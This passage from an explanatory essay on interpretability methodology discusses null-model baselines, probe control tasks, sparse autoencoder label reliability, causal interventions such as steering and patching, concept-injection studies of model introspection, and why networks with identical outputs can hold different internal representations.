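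Their most useful proposal is to edit a claim about what a state does, then rebuild the vector from the description before and after the edit. If the vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the claim. Otherwise, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors. For example, she could change "softening bad news" to "giving bad news bluntly" and see whether the reply becomes blunter. Even if it did, the model might be reacting to the content of the edit, as in the reward experiment, so the purpose of the original state would still be uncertain.

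## Would the same finding appear in a network that has learned nothing?

One way to check an interpretability method is to run it on a null model, a version of the network or the data that has deliberately been made uninformative. If the method still produces a convincing result, a similar result from a real network is weak evidence.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested many spots in the fish's brain without correcting for their number, and found some that seemed to predict which situations were emotional. If a researcher accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, a thousand tests on pure noise will yield about fifty false positives.

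Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did much the same with the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a probe trained on the activations did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests deals with weak correlations like these, but it doesn't help when a result is far above chance and a random network does equally well.

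For those cases, Méloux and colleagues compare the real network with null versions of itself instead of with chance. The researcher computes a score on the real network, such as a probe's accuracy. She then repeats the whole method on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reaches 81% on the real network, and a researcher trains the same kind of probe on 99 random networks. If four of those probes reach 81% or more, p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. If the real network were another random one, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come in the top five 5% of the time. The 1 in the numerator counts the real network, so p can never be zero. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

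### Choosing what to randomise

Random weights are only one option. A finding can beat one null model and fail against another, because they keep different things:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture, the text, and a fixed embedding for each token | Everything the network learned |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | All of the above, plus what training stored in the embeddings | What the layers learned |
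| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The link between each text and its label |
| Randomly rotated activations | The lengths of the activations and the angles between them | Their alignment with single neurons and with the layers that read them |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and whatever the network had learned by then | What it learned later |

Some of these are useless for some methods. For example, a linear probe computes the dot product of a learned vector w with an activation h. If Q is a rotation, then

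(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h

so a probe trained on rotated activations can do exactly as well as before. Rotation is a sensible null model for the claim that one particular neuron means "dog", but no linear probe will ever beat it.

When the researcher reads the network's own text, random weights have the opposite fault of being too easy to beat. A GPT-J with random weights would print random tokens, so Watkins's definitions about groups and holes would have looked meaningful by comparison, even though the trained model also produces them from an empty string. Inserting random vectors into the trained model, as suggested earlier for GPT-J, gives a stricter baseline. Dingeto also kept the trained network and used mismatched pairs to set a floor for reconstruction scores.

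A random network's activations would be unlike the training data of a verbalizer trained on a real network, and any nonsense the verbalizer produced would show only that mismatch. A fair comparison requires training a second verbalizer on the random network. It might answer the usual test questions quite well, because many of them can be answered from the input text, and random layers preserve much of that text.

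Most null models need little compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that rotating activations or shuffling labels takes at most one run of the network. They also want researchers to report their choice of null model, since it can determine the result. Image research has a similar problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found that methods for highlighting important pixels ranked differently depending on what replaced the deleted pixels.

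### What random layers pass on

Méloux and colleagues tried their test on three kinds of probe, using a hundred random networks each time. In the first experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. Their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks at any layer, although the gap grew in the later layers. This is probably because a random network still gives "terrible" the same embedding every time, so the average activation for a sentence preserves some information about which words it contains.

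When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In the third experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained layers did slightly better. The final difference was about 25 standard deviations, which is large mostly because the random networks differed so little from one another.

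These results support the objection that a random network still carries information from its input, so a trained network can fail to beat it and still represent the property in question. Méloux and colleagues accept this. They say that BERT's other layers do contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. Their test measures what training added, so it is a good test of whether a network has learned to compute a property, but too strict a test of whether its activations carry the information.

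Beating a random network isn't enough to justify a label either. The probe for dogs and cats in the first section got 88 of a hundred texts right by tracking the word "bark". Random layers might well preserve enough information about that word for a probe to do equally well, which would show the researcher that the trained network need not have learned anything about dogs. But if training had taught the network to treat "bark", "barked" and "barking" alike, its probe could beat those on every random network on a larger set of texts, even though "dog" would still be the wrong label.

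An older control leaves the network alone and changes the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe could learn a task by itself, whatever the activations represented. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

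selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was marginally more accurate on the real labels, but it could memorise nearly any labels. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

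Control tasks have drawn criticism. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that a look-up table can solve them. This makes them a poor imitation of language, where the same word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so subtracting it removes more than the probe's contribution. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which they say avoids tuning the probe for selectivity. Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one for part-of-speech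 tagging, and Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to judge a probe's accuracy.

### Convincing labels for random networks

Labels for sparse autoencoder features face a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also made versions of each model with random weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings. In a further control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so even the token's identity was lost.

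A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. To score a label, the model read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near the chance score of 0.5.

The labels for the random networks weren't wrong. A feature labelled "the word *bark*" can respond to exactly that word in a network that has learned nothing, because the structure comes from the text. Heap and colleagues give a simple account of how it could survive. If an embedding x is a sum of a few underlying features, so that x = Dz with most of z at zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

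Wx = (WD)z

The directions are different, but the same few features are active, and an autoencoder can still find them. In small simulations, random layers with a nonlinear step seemed to strengthen this structure.

A different measurement did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "bark" has H = 0. In the trained models H rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

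Trained and random networks don't always get similar scores. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smaller models. In 2024, other researchers found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because rare words often line up with rare concepts, whereas useful ideas in chess need not be rare. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find something extra in trained models.

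In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also got high label scores from a GPT-2 with random weights, but the features did not reappear when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. They propose testing for this recurrence as an additional check. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the trained GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 45% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 8% recurred in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction.

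A feature that fails this check can still be meaningful. The unstable features of different autoencoders occupied much the same region of activation space, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. A researcher who named one such feature would be naming one of many possible divisions.

Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder and leave the network as it is. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept each feature's vector close to its random starting point throughout training, with a cosine of at least 0.8. Labels for these features predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for a normal autoencoder. However, this null model is only partly random, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. When they froze the part of the autoencoder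 that decides when a feature is active, only about 30% of its features had labels with more than 70% accuracy.

The results on their artificial data set, which contained 3,200 known features, are more troubling. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. As with natural language autoencoders, good reconstruction did not mean that the learned features were correct.

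### One neuron, several meanings

Even in a trained network, a label can depend on which texts the researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and plausible label.

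To find out how common this was, they looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the top ones for a neuron, the top ones for a random direction, or a random selection. Two annotators checked each set for a shared pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| A random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
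| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators agreed on far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But they agreed on no more patterns for neurons than for random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT's geometry, in which similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction will therefore have something in common. The four collections they used also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ between collections. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

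Automated scoring has not solved this problem. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled features of autoencoders for two language models and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which compares lasting differences between features with changes in the same feature's score:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

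A value near 1 means a feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means the score carries almost no information about the feature. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M. Simulation is the correlation score of Bills and colleagues. In detection, a language model predicts from the label which passages activate the feature.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
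|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| The model that wrote the labels | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| The wording of the labels | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Drawing new examples from the same collection changed the scores a lot. With simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. A feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it is specific to one of them, but that can't explain such large changes within the same collection.

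An autoencoder's average label score can be dependable even when the scores of individual features are not. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that one autoencoder's average hardly changed over five runs with different random seeds, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. But someone who wants to know what one vector means needs the score for that individual feature.

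Chanin also used partly trained autoencoders as a check. As training went on, their scores fell on two standard benchmarks that measure whether removing certain features affects one concept and spares others. Taken literally, the scores meant that an untrained autoencoder was better than a trained one.

The scores themselves may be part of the problem. The area under the ROC curve was one of the scores that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, which used labels that were too broad or too narrow. Heap and colleagues used a score of this type to compare trained and random networks, and van der Ben and colleagues used one for detection. A stricter score might have separated the networks better. But correlation passed the tests, and the simulation scores were still unstable from one draw to the next. Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for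 a score to be reliable.

### The reader as a source of error

The BERT study also shows how easily people see patterns. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. A researcher working alone, who knows that the sentences come from a neuron and hopes to name it, would probably find more.

Choosing among outputs makes false positives more likely. Suppose a researcher looks for sixteen themes, the number Watkins reported across models, and none of them is really more common than in the null model. If she tests each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If she names the themes only after reading the outputs, she has in effect tested many more, though the exact number is unknown. Loose grading also makes false positives more likely, for example when "a small round hole" counts as a success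 for holes, for small things and for round things.

Blind labelling prevents some of this. Bolukbasi and colleagues used it for their sets of sentences, though they knew which collection each set came from. Gerasimov and colleagues applied a similar idea to the labels themselves. They had noticed that labels of unstable features tended to describe spelling, while those of stable features described phrases and meanings. To check, they showed GPT-5 a hundred labels marked 0 or 1, without explaining the marks, and asked it to sort a hundred new ones. It got 88% right, so the difference did not depend on the researchers' reading of the labels.

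Held-out examples are already common in automated labelling. Gerasimov and colleagues wrote each label from 15 passages and scored it on 14 others. Given the results from BERT, it would be safer to take the scoring passages from a different collection of texts.

Fixing the themes in advance would help most with striking outputs. Psychologists adopted this practice, called pre-registration, after many of their published findings failed to replicate, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability could benefit from it too. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Watkins's first look at GPT-J's definitions was exploratory, so it would be unfair to fault him for not listing his themes beforehand. Researchers would need a second sample before treating those themes as established.

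For that sample, a researcher could write down the sixteen themes, with a rule for what counts as each, before drawing new random vectors. She would mix GPT-J's definitions of these vectors with its definitions of the empty string, sampled at a higher temperature so that both sets were about equally varied. Two people would then sort all the definitions without knowing which were which. To test a theme, she would shuffle the source labels and count how often the shuffled data gave at least as large a difference as the real data. With sixteen themes, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/16, or about 0.003. She would need at least 319 shuffles to reach it, which would take only seconds because GPT-J wouldn't have to run again.

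## Does changing a representation change behaviour as its label predicts?

A representation can outperform every null model and still have no effect on the network's behaviour. Researchers have to change the representation to test whether it has an effect, and if they write down beforehand what its label predicts, the result can also show that the label is wrong.

### Predictions made before the output

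Researchers mostly use three interventions. Steering adds a vector, ablation removes it, and patching replaces its value with the value from another input. For a vector v of length 1 and an activation h,

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (v · h)v

patching: h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

Here α is the strength and h_source is the activation from a second text. For the vector that might mean "dog" or might mean "the word *bark*", useful tests are those for which the two labels predict different results:

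| Intervention | Prediction for "dog" | Prediction for "the word *bark*" |
|---|---|---|
| Steer while the model describes a birch wood | A dog appears | The model mentions the trees' bark |
| Ablate while the model reads about a silent greyhound and names the animal | It gets worse at naming the dog | Nothing changes |
| Patch from the greyhound text into one about a silent cat | The answer changes from "cat" to "dog" | The answer is still "cat" |

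When an intervention has no effect, the label may still be right. Makelov, Lange and Nanda point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that the network may hold the same information somewhere else, or a backup component may take over. Testing only one behaviour can also mislead, because an intervention may change one behaviour and not another. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an intervention that disrupted a model's explicit reports that a text was in Spanish but left its automatic processing of the language intact.

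### From Austin to Sacramento

The best-known success is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas and then retrieve its capital.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model, which replaces the neurons in Haiku's perceptrons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced which features contributed to the output "Austin" and sorted them into groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They settled on these labels before intervening on Haiku.

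The researchers then tested several predictions based on the labels. Suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken the "Texas" features but leave the "say a capital" features alone. It did, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Finally, they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found the corresponding "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", Haiku answered "Sacramento".

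This is much better evidence than if Haiku had started writing about California, because a vector that makes the word "California" more likely could do that without being involved in how Haiku answers the question. The answer "Sacramento" makes sense if later parts of the network treat the features as the state and retrieve its capital. But the features came from a prompt whose answer was Sacramento, so they might promote that word directly. Asking for the state's largest city with the same features active would help test this, because the label "California" predicts the answer "Los Angeles".

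Šekrst and Geld object that the features belong to the replacement model, which only approximates Haiku. But they accept the Dallas experiment as the best available standard, because the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues also give most weight to Haiku's answers. Their method guarantees some of the predicted changes in other features, so those changes are weak evidence. They got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The Dallas experiment shows that a label can pass a demanding test, but not how often labels do.

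### Ruling out other reasons for a change

Almost any vector will change the output if it is long enough, so a researcher needs to know what other vectors of the same length do. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) scales every vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the chosen strength, which makes this comparison easy. Random vectors are the usual control, but a fairly weak one, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the network uses. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as "teapot", is a stricter control because the network is likely to respond to it. If a vector labelled "dog" brings dogs into a story but the "teapot" vector does too, the "dog" vector has no special connection with dogs.

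The researcher should try several strengths and report them all. An effect that appears at only one strength, just before the text becomes incoherent, is weak evidence. She should also measure behaviour that should stay the same if the label is right. A vector for "dog" shouldn't make the model worse at arithmetic, and if it does, the change in the story may be part of general damage to the model's performance.

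Changing features at different tokens can also serve as a control. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku wrote the couplet about the carrot, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, at one token at a time. Only the change at the line break affected the final word. If the features only pushed Haiku towards saying a word, changing them closer to the end of the line should have worked at least as well. The result fits the label "planned rhyme" better than "say *rabbit*".

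This last test also shows why predictions should go beyond the words in the label. A researcher who adds the representation labelled "dog" should at least expect the word "dog" in the output. A related change that the label doesn't mention, such as a character in the story going out to buy a lead, would be more convincing.

### When a patch creates its own pathway

A patch can produce exactly the predicted output by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them into an output y:

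h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network copies its input, and the number reaches the output through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value h₂ could affect the output, but it is always zero. Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (5/√2 − 1/√2)v = (3, 2, 1)

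y = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The patch takes the difference in h₁, which does not affect the output, and writes half of it into h₂, which the network does not normally use. This changes the output from 1 to 5, as would happen if v carried the input.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and "John gave a bottle of milk to" someone, GPT-2 predicts "Mary". It does this partly by tracking the order of the names. They searched for a direction that carries this order in two places: among the hidden values of layer 8's perceptron, where earlier work had found no significant contribution, and in the activation that leaves the layer. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how far each patch reduced the correct name's lead in score over the wrong one, and how often the wrong name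 won:

| What they replaced | Reduction in the lead | Wrong name won |
|---|---|---|
| All the perceptron's hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among those values | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole activation leaving the layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing all the perceptron's hidden values also replaces the value along the chosen direction. If that direction normally carried the order of the names, the larger patch should work too, as it does for the activation leaving the layer. Another part of the perceptron could be cancelling the effect, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely.

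In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see the effect as an ordinary fact about the geometry of distributed representations. They regard a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as having found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter if patching it removes almost half the lead, even if the answer rarely changes.

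Wu and colleagues also objected to the check in the third row of the table, which removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and patches along the rest. They applied it to h₃ in the small network, the value that carries the number. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation patching along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so a good direction fails the check.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which gives 5 instead. But the remainder of the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the check can't be used to distinguish the two directions in this network. This supports the reply's conclusion for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction between the directions is artificial in their small example, since rotating the hidden values can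 exchange their roles. They argue that this is much less plausible in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix separate components.

### Maps that can fit anything

Patching along one direction is a simple case of causal abstraction. In this method, a researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running and learns a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. She then swaps one variable's value between two inputs and counts how often the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, this test can succeed for any algorithm and any network that meet fairly weak conditions.

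In one example sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the correct completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and changing it should change the answer to "Kristi". Even if the network has no such variable, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a look-up table that lists the variable's value for each activation, as long as every sentence produces a different activation. After this change, the map can turn the new value back into any activation that makes the network output "Kristi", if one exists. The output then matches the algorithm perfectly only because the map itself contains the algorithm.

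The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues got the same result with networks that couldn't. With a flexible map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, and less accurately to trained Pythia models too small to have learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

The match no longer held when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data. So testing on a different kind of input can reveal that some of these maps fail. New inputs of a familiar kind are less useful, because the maps often did well on them.

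A simple map may miss information that a network stores in a complicated way, but a complicated map may find an algorithm that the network doesn't use. One response to this dilemma is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of a causal variable, which gives this restriction some support.

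But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose a language model has an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A patch that combines the two can turn a difference in gender into a change of verb, so that the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model chooses verbs by gender.

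The model normally uses the verb direction here, unlike the dormant value in Makelov and colleagues' example. Searches with linear maps found such "parasite features" in real models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matched intervention, this doesn't show where the network represents each variable. The random networks from the last section are a useful control for flexible maps, but they may not expose a parasite feature that depends on a direction the network learned in training.

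### Injecting a known concept

Nobody knows the right label for most vectors, but concept injection uses a vector whose origin the researcher knows. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation in which he asked whether it could detect an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

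At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, the released Claude models never reported one.

Researchers know what an added vector represents only in a limited sense. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, checked their "cat" vector by confirming that it made the model talk about cats. This check is sensible, but the vector could still represent the word, the animal or a tendency to change the subject to cats. The model naming the added concept is also weak evidence of introspection, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely even without introspection. The model's yes-or-no answer about whether a concept was added is more informative, provided the vector doesn't make "yes" more likely whatever the question.

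Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers when he injected the same vectors during unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100. The model detected reversed concept vectors about as well as the originals, but the words it named for them followed no clear pattern. This suggests that a model can detect a disturbance without identifying what it represents.

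A larger replication supports that reading. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two open models. The ranges below run from the least to the most successful layer and leave out incoherent answers:

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
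| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

With zero false alarms in 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%, but the best detection rates are far above that.

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes should have resembled that concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct answers also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. They conclude that the model first detects something unusual, and continued steering then pushes it towards the right word.

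Their controls also show that injection can easily produce a false "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer and strength where its reports about itself stood out, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate, so the effect seems real, but some of its apparent detections may come from a tendency to agree.

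Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) give good reason to think that this tendency isn't the whole explanation. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors in each direction. Gemma detected the injection in both directions for 23.3% of pairs. If detection came only from a push towards "yes" along a single direction, reversing the vector should have pushed towards "no". They also found that detecting an injection and identifying the concept rely on largely different mechanisms, with identification relying on later layers.

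Gemma's ability to detect injections depends on its training. Before its training as an assistant, it reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. After that training, the false alarms disappeared. When Macar and colleagues then ablated the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Without the false-alarm rate, we couldn't tell whether the model had become better at detecting injections or just more willing to say yes.

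Training may also make models better at identifying injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) gives an example in which a 7-billion-parameter model correctly named an injected concept, "volcano", that was not in its training for the task. For models without this training, though, a report of a disturbance is more credible than the concept named in the report.

### One effect, several labels

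A successful intervention with good controls shows that a state can affect the output in the way the label predicts. If the researcher has also ruled out an artificial pathway, she can say that the state is causally relevant to the model's normal behaviour. But other labels may predict the same change. Šekrst and Geld point out that in the experiment with odd and even numbers, the state in Opus 4.6 could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

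Chalmers explains why a label that names only a concept doesn't fully specify what a system represents. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if the label gave a complete proposition, the system could believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. If adding a vector makes a model write about a war, for example, the vector might carry the belief that a war has started or the goal of starting one. To distinguish these, a researcher could add the vector while the model summarises the day's news, and again while it chooses between actions that would make a war more or less likely. The vector should mainly affect the summary if it carries the belief, and the choice if it carries the goal.

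## Can networks behave alike and represent differently?

Steering and patching change a network's internal vectors. A researcher who can only send inputs and read outputs has much less evidence about what those vectors represent, because two networks can give exactly the same outputs and still compute them from very different vectors. A few lines of algebra prove this for a simple network.

### Size and age, or their sum and difference

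A two-layer linear network computes

y = W₂W₁x

The matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and W₂ turns h into the output y. Now take any invertible matrix A, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The hidden vector changes from h to Ah, but the output is

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂(A⁻¹A)W₁x = W₂W₁x

Suppose the network estimates a vet's fee from a dog's measurements. It computes the dog's size and age, and the fee is 3 × size + 2 × age. If A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the hidden values become the sum of size and age and the difference between them. Another choice of A multiplies age by ten. For a dog of size 4 and age 2, the three versions compute:

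| What the hidden values are | Hidden values | Weights in W₂ | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and age | 4, 2 | 3, 2 | 16 |
| Sum and difference | 6, 2 | 2.5, 0.5 | 16 |
| Size and ten times age | 4, 20 | 3, 0.2 | 16 |

No input-output test can tell these versions apart, because the fees agree for every possible dog. A linear probe can't detect a rotation of the activations, and it doesn't help much here either, because it can read size from the second version by averaging the two hidden values. Steering separates the versions, but it requires access to the hidden values. Adding 1 to the first hidden value raises the fee by 3 in the first version and by 2.5 in the second.

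Which dogs are most similar can also depend on the version. We can compare the dog in the table with one of the same size but aged 5, and another of the same age but size 8. In the first version, their distances from the dog in the table are 3 and 4, so the older dog is nearer. Taking sums and differences multiplies both distances by √2, so the older dog is still nearer. But in the third version the distances are 30 and 4, so the larger dog is nearer.

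### Which kinds of noise matter

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. They found that networks can perform the same task with different hidden vectors. In one example, the network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose weights that made the items' hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved the task as well as possible. They also found that networks with identical hidden vectors can do different things if their output weights differ. For example, with different output weights, the vet's network could predict a dog's lifespan from the same size and age.

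One might hope that a good network has less freedom than this. But good performance on new inputs doesn't narrow the choice, because inserting A leaves the outputs on new inputs unchanged too. Neither does robustness to noise in the input. If the noise has variance σ², the expected error is

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + constant

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Only the product W₂W₁ appears in this formula, and A cancels out of the product.

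Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

plus a constant, where X holds all the training inputs. Now the two layers count separately. An error in an output weight does more harm when the hidden value it multiplies is large, and an error in an input weight does more harm when the output weight after it is large. For the two-year-old dog, age contributes 2² + 2² = 8 to this sum in the first version. In the version that multiplies age by ten, it contributes 20² + 0.2² = 400.04.

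A network that is as robust as possible to noise in its weights therefore has to balance its layers. This determines how similar any two inputs are in its hidden layer, but not what single neurons mean. If two neurons represent the sum and difference of size and age, each divided by √2, the total is the same as when they represent size and age separately, so rotated versions of the hidden layer are equally robust.

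This may help explain why trained networks often have sensible representations even though many others would work. Training that starts from small weights or penalises large ones favours a similar balance. Braun and colleagues call this a bias of particular systems rather than a general principle, and say that researchers shouldn't assume it without a reason.

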